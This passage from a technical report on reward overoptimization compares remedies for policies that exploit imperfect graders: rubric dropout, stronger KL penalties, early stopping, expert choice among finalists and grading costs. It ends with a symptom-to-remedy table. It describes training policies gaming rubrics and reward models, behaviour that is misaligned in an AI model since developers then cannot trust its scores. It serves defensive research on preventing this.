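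The researchers ran almost every setting once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice, and its late scores averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. The single run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The science results are more convincing because all three model sizes improved, the largest by 6 to 7 points.

They also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differ most. That run's late medical score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary rubric. They suggest that the criteria that best separate answers may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. One run is weak evidence, but it's a reason to keep testing a rubric after adding criteria to break ties.

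### Using less optimization pressure

Sometimes the developer can't improve the overseer, because experts disagree about the best answers or better grades are too expensive. The overseer may still be useful if training or selection relies on it less.

For best-of-n, this means choosing the $n$ where the best-of-n curve peaks. A smaller $n$ also saves computation, but it gives up the gains a better overseer would have made by choosing among the extra answers.

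For reinforcement learning, the developer can raise the KL penalty. The experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 47.2 on the mathematics benchmark MATH before training, on the raw scores of four reward models:

| Reward model | KL penalty 0.01 | KL penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 51.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 51.6 |
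| GRM | 39.5 | 48.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 20.8 |

With GRM, the stronger penalty turned a loss into a small gain. It also helped more than grouping GRM's scores at the weaker penalty, which gave 45.9. With ArmoRM, training did great harm at both penalties, and even the best result with grouped scores, 45.1, was below the starting policy. A developer with these results for ArmoRM shouldn't train against it at either penalty. A strong penalty also holds back real improvement. Coste and colleagues could prevent overoptimization of a single reward model with a KL penalty alone, but the penalty had to be 20 times as large as the one they used with ensembles, and the final policy was clearly worse.

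Stopping earlier does much the same as a stronger penalty, and it's easier to adjust because the developer can choose the checkpoint afterwards. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, training with the ordinary rubric reached a peak above the late average of training with dropout on both subjects (31.2% against 30.1%, and 67.5% against 57.4%). The winner's curse inflates these peaks slightly, but not enough to explain the ten-point gap. Dropout adds little if the developer has a trusted reference to find the peak, and is more useful when reference grades are too rare to show when to stop.

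Another option is to let the overseer choose a few finalists and have an expert pick the winner. Suppose scores and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and the expert always recognises the best finalist. With sixteen answers per prompt, the average gain in quality over a random pick, in standard deviations, would be roughly:

| Who chooses | Answers the expert reads | Gain |
|---|---|---|
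| Overseer alone | 0 | 0.88 |
| Expert, from the overseer's top two | 2 | 1.3 |
| Expert, from the overseer's top four | 4 | 1.5 |
| Expert alone | 16 | 1.77 |

Reading a quarter of the answers gives the expert most of the gain of reading them all. A real expert makes mistakes, so the actual gains would be smaller. The expert can also reject all the finalists, which protects users from a rare disastrous answer that the overseer scores highly. Experts can do this for important individual outputs but not for the hundreds of thousands of answers in a training run. During training, they can instead choose among a few checkpoints, and the answers they reject can help the developer write new criteria.

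### What the options cost

The prices in *Rubric Dropout* can be used to compare early stopping with a better judge. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 and $15. If each grading takes 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it costs $0.00075 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.0165 with Claude. A run of 600 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, requires about 1.23 million gradings.

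| Plan | Cost of grading |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini grades everything, with no tests | $920 |
| GPT-4o-mini grades, Claude tests 1,000 answers every 20 steps, and the run stops at step 300 | $725 |
| GPT-4o-mini grades everything, and Claude regrades the top four answers of each sixteen | $6,000 |
| Claude grades everything | $20,300 |

The second plan assumes that quality peaks at step 240, as in the medical run, and that the developer stops after three more tests. The tests cost $264, but stopping early saves $460 on training grades, as well as the computation for 300 training steps. In this case testing saves more than it costs, and the developer keeps a policy from near the peak.

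Unlike early stopping, a stronger verifier can raise the peak, as it did in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. Regrading only the top four answers with Claude might provide part of that benefit for less than a third of the price of using Claude throughout, but nobody seems to have tested this. It also creates a problem for GRPO, because if Claude is stricter, the four regraded answers may score below answers that only GPT-4o-mini graded. The developer would have to correct for the average difference between the judges, or train only on the regraded answers.

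The regrading plan costs about $5,300 more than early stopping. If a physician's grade costs $25, that would pay for about 210 grades. That's far too few to supervise the training, but it may be enough to find out why poor answers get the highest scores, so it makes sense to buy some before paying for a better judge.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Symptom | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
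| Top answers tie, but experts agree on which is better | The rubric lacks a criterion that separates them, or the scale is too coarse | Write criteria from pairs of top answers, or compare answers directly |
| Equally good answers get different scores | The overseer rewards noise or style | Group similar scores and accept ties |
| Poor answers reach the top, and similar reward models disagree about them | One reward model has errors that the others don't share | Use the lowest score of several, or penalise disagreement |
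| Poor answers meet every criterion | The rubric omits something important | Attack and repair the rubric, and add penalties for errors |
| The verifier credits criteria that answers don't meet | The verifier is too weak, or the criteria have several parts | Use a stronger verifier and split the criteria |
| The score keeps rising while the reference grade falls | The policy exploits the overseer | Go back to the best checkpoint, then repair the overseer; use dropout if reference grades are scarce |
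| Quality peaks at a small n or early in training, and no repair is affordable | The overseer is reliable only under mild selection | Use a smaller n, a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping, and have experts choose among finalists |
| Quality falls even under mild selection | The overseer gives the wrong signal from the start | Don't train against it |
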